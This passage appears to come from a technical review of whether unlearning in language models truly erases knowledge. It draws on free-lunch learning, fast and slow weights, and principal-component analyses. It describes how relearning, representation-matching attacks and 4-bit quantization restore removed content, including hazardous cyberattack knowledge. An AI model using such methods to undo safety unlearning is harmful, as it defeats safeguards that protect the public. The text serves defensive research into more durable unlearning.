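A network may also improve on A1 because A2 taught it something that applies to both sets. Such generalisation would help even a network that had never learned A1, whereas recovery depends on the original learning. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, Atkins and Murre (1998) distinguished the two effects in networks trained by gradient descent. In networks with a hidden layer between input and output, they found recovery without generalisation. Across different learning conditions, recovery was greater when the weights moved further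 back towards their original values.

This is what we would expect from the linear formula, and it extends the idea to networks somewhat more like a language model. It also suggests a way to test the third claim of the memory hypothesis, that behaviour returns because retraining undoes the change unlearning made. Researchers could check whether retraining moves a language model's weights back towards their values before unlearning or in a new direction.

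### Why a large model needs shared structure

Deeb and Roger retrained models with eight billion weights on 628 facts, and the models regained most of their lost accuracy. If the inputs and the forgetting had been random, the expected recovery would have been 628 divided by eight billion, or less than one part in ten million. Each fact may constrain more than one combination of weights, because it involves several tokens and many outputs. But even if each fact constrained a thousand combinations, the expected recovery would still be below 0.01%.

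Stone and Jupp proved that free-lunch learning becomes almost certain as a network grows, but only if the number of items grows in proportion to the number of weights. They also stress that A1 and A2 need not resemble each other. They write that relearning to ride a unicycle could improve someone's French if the same neurons encoded both. Unrelated items can affect each other this way in a small network because random inputs overlap by chance. In the two-weight example, the inputs are 45 degrees apart. If they had been at right angles, relearning the second item would have left the first unchanged. In a space with billions of dimensions, random directions are almost always very close to right angles.

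The free lunch in a large model must therefore come from overlap that isn't due to chance. Either the relearned and held-back examples share structure, or unlearning changed the weights in a direction common to both. When its weights change only slightly, a deep network behaves approximately like the linear one, with the gradient of its output on each example in place of the input $x$. Two facts overlap in this sense if training on one moves the weights in a direction that also affects the output on the other.

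This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that questions in the same form about other authors restored unlearned names better than questions on the same topic. The gradients of the same-form questions were closer to those of the test questions, as the linear account requires. Their internal representations, measured at the last token, were also closer. The same-form questions were not in the forget set, but they still serve as A2 because the model had learned them in fine-tuning and gradient ascent had damaged its answers about retained authors too.

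On this account, shared form and shared topic are both rough proxies for overlap between gradients, which researchers can measure directly. Either can create overlap, so form need not always matter more than topic.

### Drift, decay and unrelated training

The formula $n_2/n$ assumes that forgetting is random drift, with $v$ equally likely to point in any direction. In their 2008 paper, Stone and Jupp considered decay instead, in which every weight shrinks towards zero by the same proportion, so the weights become $r w_0$, with $r$ between 0 and 1. Under this kind of forgetting, relearning A2 makes A1 worse on average.

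If all the weights halve, every output becomes half the correct answer $d$. Relearning A2 then adds $0.5\, P_2 w_0$ to the weights, which corrects the answers in A2 and changes the output for an item in A1 by $0.5\, x_1 \cdot P_2 w_0$. This change depends on the inputs and answers in A2, not on the correct answer for A1, so it is as likely to move the output away from $d$ as towards it. Adding an unrelated number to an existing error increases the average squared error. With 100 weights and two sets of 50 items, the predicted increase is $(1-r)^2$ per item, which doubles the error caused by decay. Simulations confirmed that relearning does more harm the further the weights have shrunk.

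Drift is independent of the inputs in A1, so removing any part of it helps on average. Under decay, by contrast, $v$ points along $w_0$, which the network learned from those inputs and their answers. Nobody knows which kind of forgetting is more common in the brain. Stone and Jupp speculate that evolution may have favoured drift because it makes relearning more useful, although drift tends to enlarge the weights and so probably uses more energy.

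Training on something entirely new can also revive an old memory, at least briefly. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) taught a network 100 pairs of binary patterns (task A), then disturbed its weights, either by training it on five other pairs or by shifting the weights at random by a similar distance. They then trained it on five new pairs (task C) while monitoring its performance on task A. They ran this 380 times with each kind of disturbance. When training had caused the forgetting, performance on task A improved in 63.4% of runs after the first pass through task C, but in fewer than half after the fifth. When random shifts had caused it, 65.3% of runs improved after the first pass, and the share stayed above half for all 50 passes.

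Their explanation is geometric. Suppose forgetting has moved the weights a distance $r$ from their ideal position for task A, and the solution to task C lies at a distance $d$ from that position. In a space with many dimensions, these two displacements are probably almost at right angles. After the weights have travelled a fraction $s$ of the way to the new solution, their squared distance from the ideal position is roughly

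$$(1-s)^2 r^2 + s^2 d^2.$$

The weights' distance from the ideal position always falls at first, because moving toward any unrelated point undoes a little of the old displacement. But if $d$ is five times $r$, the weights get only about 2% closer, and after 8% of the route they are farther away than when they started.

Harvey and Stone counted how many runs improved but did not report by how much. They also mention Hinton's suggestion that training on task C might only make the outputs less extreme, which would reduce the squared error without restoring any associations.

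This transient effect may help explain why filler text seemed to revive Harry Potter answers when Yoon and colleagues took the best score at any step, but not when BLUR measured only once, at the end. A short-lived improvement would raise the best score and could be gone by the end of the pass. Random fluctuation would produce much the same pattern, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the last one. Running the same comparison on a model that never learned the material would help separate the two explanations.

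Palit and colleagues cite Harvey and Stone, together with Atkins and Murre, as forerunners of recent work on language models that seem to forget old abilities during fine-tuning and then recover them easily.

### What gradient ascent does to the weights

Unlearning by gradient ascent does not shrink the weights uniformly, and it changes them randomly only in a special case. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) analyses models with enough weights to fit all their training data perfectly. At a perfect fit the gradient of the loss is zero, so ascent has no direction to follow, and unlearning methods that combine it with added noise only add the noise. The weights would then drift randomly, and in a large model relearning a few items would recover almost nothing.

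A language model does not fit its pretraining text perfectly, so ascent does have a direction. In a linear model, the gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input, and the forgetting vector is therefore a weighted sum of the forget-set inputs:

$$v = \sum_i c_i x_i$$

Relearning A2 removes everything that the examples in A2 contributed to this sum, because those contributions lie entirely in the directions that A2 spans. It also removes any part of A1's contributions that lies in those directions, so only the rest of them can remain.

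Suppose five facts have the same sentence form, and each input is the sum of a shared part, the template, and a private part, the name. All these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If ascent pushes equally on every fact, with each $c_i$ equal to 1, the output for the first fact is wrong by 6, because its own example contributes 2 and each of the other four contributes 1 through the template. Relearning the other four reduces this error to 1.2, so the squared error falls from 36 to 1.44, a recovery of 96%. Without the template, the output would be wrong by 1 both before and after relearning the other four, so there would be no recovery.

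Depending on how much the examples overlap, relearning some of them after gradient ascent can therefore restore far more of the others than it would after random drift, or none at all. Two theoretical results are consistent with this. For a linear classifier, *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that ascent on a single example, with a suitable step size, can bring the weights close to a solution for the remaining data. Ascent then removes little more than that example's own contribution, which relearning unrelated examples would not restore. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that ascent-based methods often fail when the forget and retain sets are correlated. In one simple model, such methods could produce a result further from a properly retrained model than the original was.

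When Yoon and colleagues reworded the forget set, which came close to removing the template from the five-fact example, the recovery disappeared. The account also helps to explain why unlearning methods differed in Deeb and Roger's results on invented birth years. RMU pushes the representations of all forget-set text towards the same point, so much of the damage is shared by every fact. After RMU, retraining on some of the birth years largely restored the others.

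However, the recovery rate for the birth years was below 35%, close to chance, after gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set. These facts all had the same form, so recovery should have been strong if they behaved like the five-fact example. Ascent may have damaged the part unique to each fact too badly for restoring the shared template to bring it back, especially if fine-tuning had stored the years only weakly.

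The result of their test with knowledge confined to the first half of the layers is harder to explain by the questions' shared form. After unlearning, that model still answered 82% of the retain-set questions correctly, and these had the same form as the forget-set questions. The template must have been largely intact, yet the hidden birth years returned. The network's representations of the unlearned people must have shared something else, perhaps a direction that the later layers had learned to use to distinguish them from the people in the retain set.

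## Fast-changing and slow-changing parts of a network

Free-lunch learning does not require the separate fast and slow components that the memory hypothesis assumes. The idea comes from psychology and neuroscience, where several models include such components by design, but none of these models is about machine unlearning.

### Two weights on every connection

Hinton and Plaut's *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (1987) gave every connection in a network two weights. The slow weight holds lasting knowledge, the fast weight holds temporary knowledge, and the strength of the connection is their sum. Both change in response to the same error, but the fast weight changes more quickly and also shrinks by 1% after every update. By the end of a long training run, the errors are tiny, so the shrinking outpaces any new learning in the fast weights, and almost all the knowledge is in the slow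 weights.

They taught such a network 100 random pairs of binary patterns and then five new pairs, which made its answers on the first 100 less accurate. Next they retrained it on some of the old pairs. During the first few passes, its answers on the other old pairs improved almost as much as its answers on the retrained ones, even when they retrained it on only 10 of the 100. This improvement on pairs that were not retrained is called free-lunch learning.

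The fast weights can hide knowledge temporarily. During retraining, they take on values that cancel what the five new pairs did to the slow weights. The old pairs return, while the new ones disappear from the network's answers but remain in its slow weights. As the fast weights decay, the new pairs come back without any retraining. Unlearning would have to hide older knowledge instead, but a fast change would still cancel a slow one, and the hidden knowledge could return if the fast change faded before the slow one did.

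### Spontaneous recovery in reaching movements

Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, used a similar idea to explain how people adapt their movements. On trial $n$ a disturbance $f(n)$ pushes the hand off course and the person compensates by $x(n)$, which leaves an error $e(n) = f(n) - x(n)$. The compensation is the sum of a fast and a slow component, $x = x_f + x_s$, and both learn from the error:

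$$\begin{aligned} x_f(n+1) &= A_f\, x_f(n) + B_f\, e(n) \\ x_s(n+1) &= A_s\, x_s(n) + B_s\, e(n) \end{aligned}$$

Each $A$ is the fraction that a component retains from one trial to the next, and each $B$ sets how strongly the component responds to error. The fast component responds more strongly and retains less than the slow one.

Suppose the slow component is at +0.6 and the fast one at −0.6. They sum to zero, so the person behaves as if they had learned nothing. Suppose also that there is no further error, and that at each step the slow component retains 0.99 of its value and the fast one 0.6. After five steps, the slow component is at 0.57 and the fast one at −0.05, so the behaviour is back at about 0.52. It peaks at 0.54 after eight steps and then fades with the slow component, to 0.22 after 100 steps.

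To test this prediction, Smith and colleagues had 14 people reach for targets while holding the handle of a robot arm. The faster the hand moved, the harder the arm pushed it sideways, and over about 130 reaches the participants learned to push back. The force then reversed for 15 reaches, which was enough to cancel the learned response. After that, the arm held the hand to a straight path, leaving no sideways error to learn from, and recorded how hard the participants pushed against it. At first they did not push at all, or pushed the wrong way. Over the next 10 to 20 reaches, the response to the first force reappeared, then slowly faded.

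In the best fit to the data, the slow component had a retention of 0.992 and a learning rate of 0.02, while the fast component had a retention of 0.59 and a learning rate of 0.21. With these values, the slow component in the model is at about +0.24 and the fast one at −0.43 after the 15 reversed reaches. Their sum then rises to 0.22 within nine reaches and falls to about half of that by the ninetieth. A model with a single component predicts no rebound.

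The two-component model also produces savings. Someone with the slow component at +0.5 and the fast one at −0.5 performs like a beginner. But if the first force returns, they compensate for 43% of it after one trial and 59% after two, compared with 23% and 32% for a real beginner.

Other mechanisms could cause the same rebound. According to *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation*, the fast component may be a deliberate strategy of aiming to one side. If so, the earlier adaptation should reappear when people stop using the strategy. In *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, a rebound can come either from slow and fast processes or from a separate system that predicts the disturbance. Smith and colleagues also point out that their data cannot show whether both components learn directly from errors or the slow one learns only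 from the fast one.

### Slow stores that learn from fast ones

Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, place the fast and slow components inside a single synapse. They describe it as a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the strength of the synapse, and learning adds liquid to that beaker or removes some. The other beakers stand for hidden chemical processes. If $u_k$ is the level in beaker $k$, $C_k$ the beaker's area and $g_{k,k+1}$ the width of the tube to the next one, then

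$$C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1,k}\,(u_{k-1} - u_k) - g_{k,k+1}\,(u_k - u_{k+1}).$$

Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so each level changes about four times more slowly than the last. A chain of 12 can therefore hold traces for tens of millions of time steps. Liquid flows both ways, so new learning seeps into the slow beakers, and they pull the first one back towards their level. A memory's strength then falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and how long it stays readable grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses. In earlier models with realistic limits on synaptic strength, that time grew at most with the square root of the number of synapses.

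One simulation strengthened a synapse five times and then weakened it once, and the weakening lasted. It strengthened another synapse 50 times and weakened it twice, which brought it to about the same strength as the first synapse. This time the weakening was temporary, because the slow beakers were still full and their contents flowed back into the first beaker. If language models worked this way, a short round of unlearning after long pretraining would wear off by itself.

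In the theory of complementary learning systems, the fast and slow stores are different parts of the brain. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the hippocampus stores each event quickly as a sparse pattern, in which few cells are active and the patterns for similar events overlap little. The neocortex learns slowly and uses distributed, overlapping patterns. The hippocampus later reinstates an event in the neocortex many times, for instance during sleep, and each repetition slightly changes the connections there.

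The neocortex has to learn slowly because its patterns overlap. McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about animals and plants, then taught it about the penguin, a bird that swims but cannot fly. When they taught it the penguin facts quickly and on their own, they damaged what it had learned about other animals. The damage did not occur when they mixed the new facts with continued training on the original ones. A low learning rate also makes each weight depend on a longer run of past examples, so it reflects what those examples have in common rather than the peculiarities of the latest one.

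In this theory the fast store trains the slow one and does not hide it, so losing the hippocampus should remove recent memories, not uncover old ones. In two studies, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while those that lost it later did much better. The slow trace must have grown stronger in the meantime, which may also help explain why ECT affects recent memories most. McClelland and colleagues therefore reject a simpler account in which the brain stores every memory in both places from the start and the two copies fade at different speeds. If that were right, animals without a hippocampus should do worse the longer ago they learned something. Unlearning has no second stage in which a slow trace strengthens, because it acts directly on the weights that hold the knowledge, and nothing transfers the change elsewhere afterwards.

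### Why a stored model does not recover by itself

In these models, spontaneous recovery depends on a component that keeps fading or settling when the learner has nothing new to correct. A stored network's weights don't change when it answers prompts, so if unlearning has cancelled +0.6 with −0.6, the sum stays at zero indefinitely.

The rebound in people may not depend on time alone either. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which motor memory hardly changed during rests of up to an hour but faded over trials without error feedback. But those trials changed the person's memory, whereas prompts do not change a model's weights.

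Further training could in principle supply the missing decay, but weight decay, which many developers use, would not. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which reduces the original knowledge and the unlearning change in the same proportion, so +0.6 and −0.6 would still cancel. To bring the old behaviour back, the decay would have to act on the unlearning change alone and pull the weights towards their values before unlearning, not towards zero as weight decay does.

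### What "slow" can mean when all weights learn alike

Without decay, Hinton and Plaut's fast and slow weights act as a single weight. If both weights on a connection follow the same gradient $g$ with learning rates $\eta_f$ and $\eta_s$, their sum changes by $-(\eta_f + \eta_s)\,g$ at each step, exactly as a single weight with a higher learning rate would. The two components of the motor model also act as one if both retain everything. Only their total then affects later learning, so someone whose components are +0.6 and −0.6, which sum to zero, relearns no faster than a beginner and shows no savings.

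An ordinary network still learns some things faster than others, because its inputs vary more in some directions than in others. Consider a single layer whose output is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the representation it receives. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of $h$ along component $k$, and let $d_k$ be the distance of the weights from their ideal value along that component. If the layer minimises squared error by gradient descent, then after $T$ steps

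$$d_k(T) = (1 - \eta\sigma_k^2)^T\, d_k(0) \approx e^{-\eta\sigma_k^2 T}\, d_k(0).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is the same everywhere, but training corrects errors along a dominant component quickly because they strongly affect the output on many examples. Errors along a minor component affect the output only slightly, so training takes far longer to correct them. "Slow" therefore describes a direction under particular training data rather than a separate store, and the same direction could be fast under other data.

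### Where unlearning and relearning act

Xiao and colleagues measured these differences in unlearned language models. They studied the MLP blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, the parts of each layer that many researchers believe hold much of its factual knowledge. In each of the 32 layers, they recorded the 4,096 numbers that the block produces for every token in the forget set, and found the components $v_k$ along which these numbers vary most. They then repeated the recording after unlearning and again after relearning. If $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ are the original, unlearned and relearned representations of a token, two ratios describe what happened along each component:

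$$\text{Change}_k = \frac{|\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle|}{\sum_j |\langle h_u - h_o, v_j\rangle|} \qquad\qquad \text{Recovery}_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle}$$

A component's change ratio is its share of all the movement that unlearning caused. Its recovery ratio is the fraction of its own movement that relearning reversed. For example, if unlearning moves a component from 10 to 2 and relearning brings it back to 9.5, its recovery ratio is 7.5/8, or 94%.

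A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance and most of the change. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along these components, but much less of it along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, with only a quarter of the forget set, and when they trained LoRA adapters instead of the full weights.

These measurements bear on the third claim of the memory hypothesis, that behaviour returns because relearning undoes what unlearning did. Along the dominant components, the representations move back towards where they were before unlearning rather than settling somewhere new. But the recordings cover the whole forget set, and the model had just been retrained on most of it, so they are weaker evidence about the facts held back from retraining.

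Two theorems explain the pattern. According to the first, the average squared movement during unlearning is proportional to the variance of the component:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h_u - h_o, v_k\rangle^2\big] \propto \sigma_k^2 + \text{a small noise term}$$

A component with a hundred times the variance of another should therefore move about ten times as far. But it also varies ten times as much from token to token, so it moves no further than the other relative to its normal range. Unlearning thus moves dominant components further in absolute terms, but the theorem does not imply that it leaves minor ones untouched.

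The second theorem gives the recovery after $T$ steps of relearning, where $c$ is a positive constant:

$$\text{Recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T)$$

Suppose that $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ equals 3 for a dominant component. Its recovery is then $1 - e^{-3}$, or 95%. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, this product is 0.03 and the recovery is only 3%. That component would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%.

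The formula implies that every component recovers eventually, but Xiao and colleagues give a separate reason why some may not. They argue that dominant components carry what related examples have in common, such as topic or syntax, so the gradients from different retraining examples point in the same direction and add up. Gradients along minor components, which carry what is particular to one example, point in different directions and largely cancel, however long training lasts. Similarly, in the five-fact example, retraining on four facts repaired only the template they shared with the fifth.

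The theorems assume that representations change in proportion to changes in the weights, which is realistic only when the changes are small. They also assume that a training step on one example moves the representation of every other example by about the same amount. This is exact only for an infinitely wide network, and it builds in much of what a held-out test is meant to check, which is whether retraining on some facts affects others. The retraining data must also have the same dominant components as the forget set. Xiao and colleagues argue that the general pattern holds when these assumptions are moderately violated, and their measurements agree, but the exact percentages would not carry over to a real model.

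### Unlearning along minor components

If changes along dominant components are easy to reverse, unlearning that avoids them should last longer. Xiao and colleagues tested this with minor component unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant part of a representation before computing the forget loss:

$$P_\perp(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k$$

Here $v_0$ is the direction of the average representation and the other $v_k$ are the strongest components. The loss then depends mainly on what remains, so training makes most of its changes there.

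They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains the MLP outputs to be at right angles to their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an existing method that removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table gives accuracy on the cyberattack questions, on which the original model scored 57.6%.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
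| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After RMU alone, relearning restored almost everything. After MLP Breaking with both additions, it raised accuracy only to 31.6%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was almost unchanged at 64.7%, whereas RMU had reduced it from 65.1% to 52.8%. MCU contributed little by itself. For MLP Breaking, most of the improvement came from CIR, which also steers unlearning away from dominant directions. A variant that combined CIR with sharpness-aware minimization instead of MCU held accuracy to 28.5% on these questions, but it did worse than the MCU variant on biology questions and dates.

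With about forty held-back questions, each accounts for roughly 2.5 percentage points, so the drop from 37.2% to 31.6% amounts to about two questions. Stronger evidence for MCU is that adding it to MLP Breaking and CIR lowered the score after relearning on all three sets of questions, in both Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

In a control experiment, Xiao and colleagues varied which directions the loss ignores and kept everything else the same. Accuracy after relearning was 31.6% when they removed 32 dominant directions, 36.9% for 32 from further down the ranking and 37.6% for 32 random ones. The last two are close to the 37.2% without any removal, so the benefit came specifically from removing the dominant directions.

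Two models, one unlearned with MCU and one without, had forgotten equally well, each scoring about 24% after unlearning. Relearning raised the score to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it. Unlearning had taken 96 steps without MCU and 208 with it. These results fit the idea that minor components change slowly in either direction, but the more durable model had also received more than twice as many unlearning steps.

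On the biology questions, accuracy after relearning was 35.4% when MCU left the average direction $v_0$ in place and 26.4% when it removed it. On the cyberattack questions, the choice made almost no difference. Hinton and Plaut's analysis suggests why an average could matter. In their simplest network, each input unit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Retraining on one random pair then gives another pair, on average, 25% of the benefit of retraining on it directly, however large the network is. This happens because the inputs share a positive average, which keeps them from being at right angles to each other. If the inputs average zero, the benefit from a single pair shrinks as the network grows.

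The second theorem implies that changes along minor components are mainly slow to reverse, so a longer or better-aimed attack might still succeed. Xiao and colleagues tried one such attack, in which someone who still has the original model trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's internal representations of the retraining questions. The attack raised accuracy on the held-back cyberattack questions from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original score, when the model had been unlearned with gradient ascent. It raised accuracy only from 25.8% to 28.7% when the model had been unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU.

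### Slower is not the same as more distributed

According to the memory hypothesis, what survives unlearning is both slower to change and more distributed than what unlearning changes. In Xiao and colleagues' results, these properties do not occur together, because the directions that change quickly are widely shared and the slow ones are specific to particular examples. Palit and colleagues found the same pattern in their fine-tuning experiment, with a quick shift common to all the old facts and a slow loss specific to each.

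The surviving trace could be specific to one example and still be widely distributed. Every component is a direction in a space of 4,096 numbers, and a minor component can involve as many of those numbers as a dominant one. However, neither the trace's slowness nor its resistance to relearning is evidence that it is widely distributed.

The hypothesis seems to take its pairing of "slow" with "distributed" from the contrast between the hippocampus and the neocortex. A language model has no hippocampus, so a better comparison is between different kinds of learning within the neocortex. McClelland and colleagues expect the neocortex to consolidate what an event shares with others most easily, while the event's peculiarities take longer and may never consolidate. Shared knowledge is the part that changes fast within a single slow store, as it is in Xiao and colleagues' networks. If the comparison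 holds, a model that has unlearned a fact may keep what is unique to that fact but be unable to use it until relearning repairs what the fact shares with others.

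## Hidden or erased: recovery without relearning

Removed content that returns without relearning is stronger evidence that the old knowledge was still there than content that returns after relearning. In some experiments, the content returned while the model trained only on other material, and in others it returned after a change to the weights that involved no training.

### Old facts that return by themselves

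Palit and colleagues pretrained a small language model on invented biographies of 4,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They split the possible answers to each question into two halves, and gave the 2,000 people in group A answers from the first half and the 2,000 in group B answers from the second. Once the model knew all these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again.

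When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B changed little at first, but recall of group A fell from near-perfect to 12% in about 50 steps. Recall of group A then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, before beginning a slow decline. In a second version of the model, which was closer to ordinary language models because it included MLP blocks, recall of group A fell to 53%, returned to 93% and later declined to 75%.

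Nothing in the new biographies could have taught the model about the people in group A. For most facts about them, other answers had merely outranked the correct one. At the lowest point, the first model still scored the correct answer above all others from group A's half for 86% of the facts, but it scored answers from group B's half even higher.

### Why the facts disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a network simple enough to analyse. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact $i$ is

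$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every fact, $e_i$ is random and specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to the form of the question. A first layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state $h_i = W_1 k_i$. Normalization then rescales every hidden state to the same length, and a second layer turns the result into a probability for each answer.

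Training on new facts changes $W_1$, which also moves the hidden states of old facts. How far an old state moves depends on the overlap between the old and new keys, which is about $\alpha$ for every pair. If $\bar\delta_B$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states of the new facts, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ moves at the rate

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B.$$

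The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together. This common shift is large only if the errors on the new facts point in a similar direction. They do when all the new answers lie in one half, because the model starts by spreading its predictions over both halves, and every correction moves them toward the half with the new answers. The shift therefore raises the scores of group B's answers whatever the question. If the new answers come from both halves, the corrections largely cancel.

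Normalization later causes the shift to reverse. Since the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shift shrinks the part that is specific to each fact. For example, if the specific part has length 1 and the shift has length 2 at right angles to it, their sum has length 2.24, and rescaling that sum to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 0.45. Early in fine-tuning, this shrinking lowers the loss because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift weakens correct information, so gradient descent reduces it.

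If $s$ is the length of the shift, $\sigma$ the length of the specific part and $d$ the number of entries in a hidden state, then

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}.$$

$\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current predictions, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the specific parts. $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ soon falls to almost zero, because the shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it. The shift then grows while $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative and shrinks once it turns positive. $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ takes a while to turn positive because the error on one new fact affects its own hidden state with weight only $1/n_B$, where $n_B$ is the number of new facts, while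 anything the errors have in common affects every state with weight $\alpha$.

All three ingredients are necessary. Reducing the shared structure in the keys slowed the collapse, and when the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, forgetting was only gradual. Without normalization, recall of the old facts collapsed and never recovered.

The slow decline comes from small, random overlaps between the specific parts of old and new keys. These overlaps shift each old fact in its own direction, and no term in the equations reverses the shift. When the simple network got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer to the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer to a random new fact.

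### Taking the shift away

If the common shift causes the collapse, subtracting it should bring the old facts back. At each stage of fine-tuning, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the model's output scores across all group A facts of one kind and subtracted it. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In the model with MLP blocks, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. The average is the same for everyone in the group, so subtracting it could not have supplied individual birthplaces, and that information must have survived.

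Rehearsing some of the old facts had a similar but weaker effect. When the experimenters mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the simple network's fine-tuning data, the lowest recall of the other 112 rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. The linear account of free-lunch learning would lead us to expect this, since the collapse is shared across facts and the slow decline is specific to each fact.

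Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts, 87% of which the model recalled, while fine-tuning it on one of two kinds of new fact. The first kind was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and languages. The second was about real products whose manufacturers the model could not name.

With the invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then partly recovered, as before. With the real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute this to the type of product being a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful for choosing among the new answers and training never reverses the shift.

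The prompts for the old facts varied too much to calculate a common shift in the hidden states, so the researchers edited the weights instead. For each of 112 weight matrices, they took the difference between the current weights and those before fine-tuning, and removed its strongest direction (the top singular component). This direction typically held about 15% of the difference's squared size. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table gives recall of the old facts.

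| New facts | Step | No edit | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The edit also removed some of the new knowledge. At step 400, recall of the new facts fell from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. However, the edit did more than return the model to an earlier stage of training. When the edited model recalled 34% of the new product facts, it recalled 88% of the old facts, whereas the unedited model had recalled 73% at the same point in its learning.

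The random control shows that the size of the edit does not explain its effect. But this control is easy to pass, because a random direction in such a large matrix barely overlaps with anything the model uses. Removing the second-strongest direction would have been a harder test.

The edit also depends on the weights from before fine-tuning, which contain all the old facts. Subtracting the whole update would restore every fact without showing that any had survived. Even one direction per matrix contains hundreds of thousands of numbers, enough in principle to carry some information about 422 facts. The evidence that facts survived is therefore weaker for the real products, where only the edit brought facts back, than for the invented people, where some returned during training.

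These experiments concern ordinary fine-tuning, and only one of the models was pretrained on real text. Palit and colleagues add that the two kinds of new fact differ in other ways. Unlearning could well produce a similar shift, because it lowers the probability of many texts with a common form, and Xiao and colleagues found that it mostly moves the dominant components. But the shift would not reverse in the same way, because in fine-tuning it eventually interferes with what the model is learning, while an unlearning loss continues to reward it. If the shift interfered with later training on other material, that training might reverse it.

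The same edit would also directly test the third claim of the memory hypothesis, that behaviour returns when the change made by unlearning is undone. A developer with the weights from before and after unlearning could remove the strongest direction of the difference between them and see whether the behaviour comes back.

### Rounding the weights

Unlearned text can return without any training. Developers often round a model's weights to a few bits each, which is called quantization, so that it needs less memory. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, did this to models that had unlearned Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. With $N$ bits, a weight $w$ becomes

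$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}},$$

where the maximum is taken over a block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. At 8 bits the step is about 1.6. If unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 5, rounding to 4 bits erases the change but rounding to 8 bits preserves it.

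Unlearning tends to make small changes to a model's weights. Developers typically use learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the pretraining of Llama 3 8B, and the retain term discourages large changes. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of passages from the Harry Potter novels matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both unlearning methods included a term that kept predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model.

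| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| Unlearned by NPO | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Rounding the unlearned models to 8 bits made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues report that, across the methods with a retain term, the models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits. The 83% seems to be relative to the original model rounded to 4 bits, because they report 89% for gradient ascent on the novels, where the unlearned model scored 75.6 at 4 bits and the original scored 85.3.

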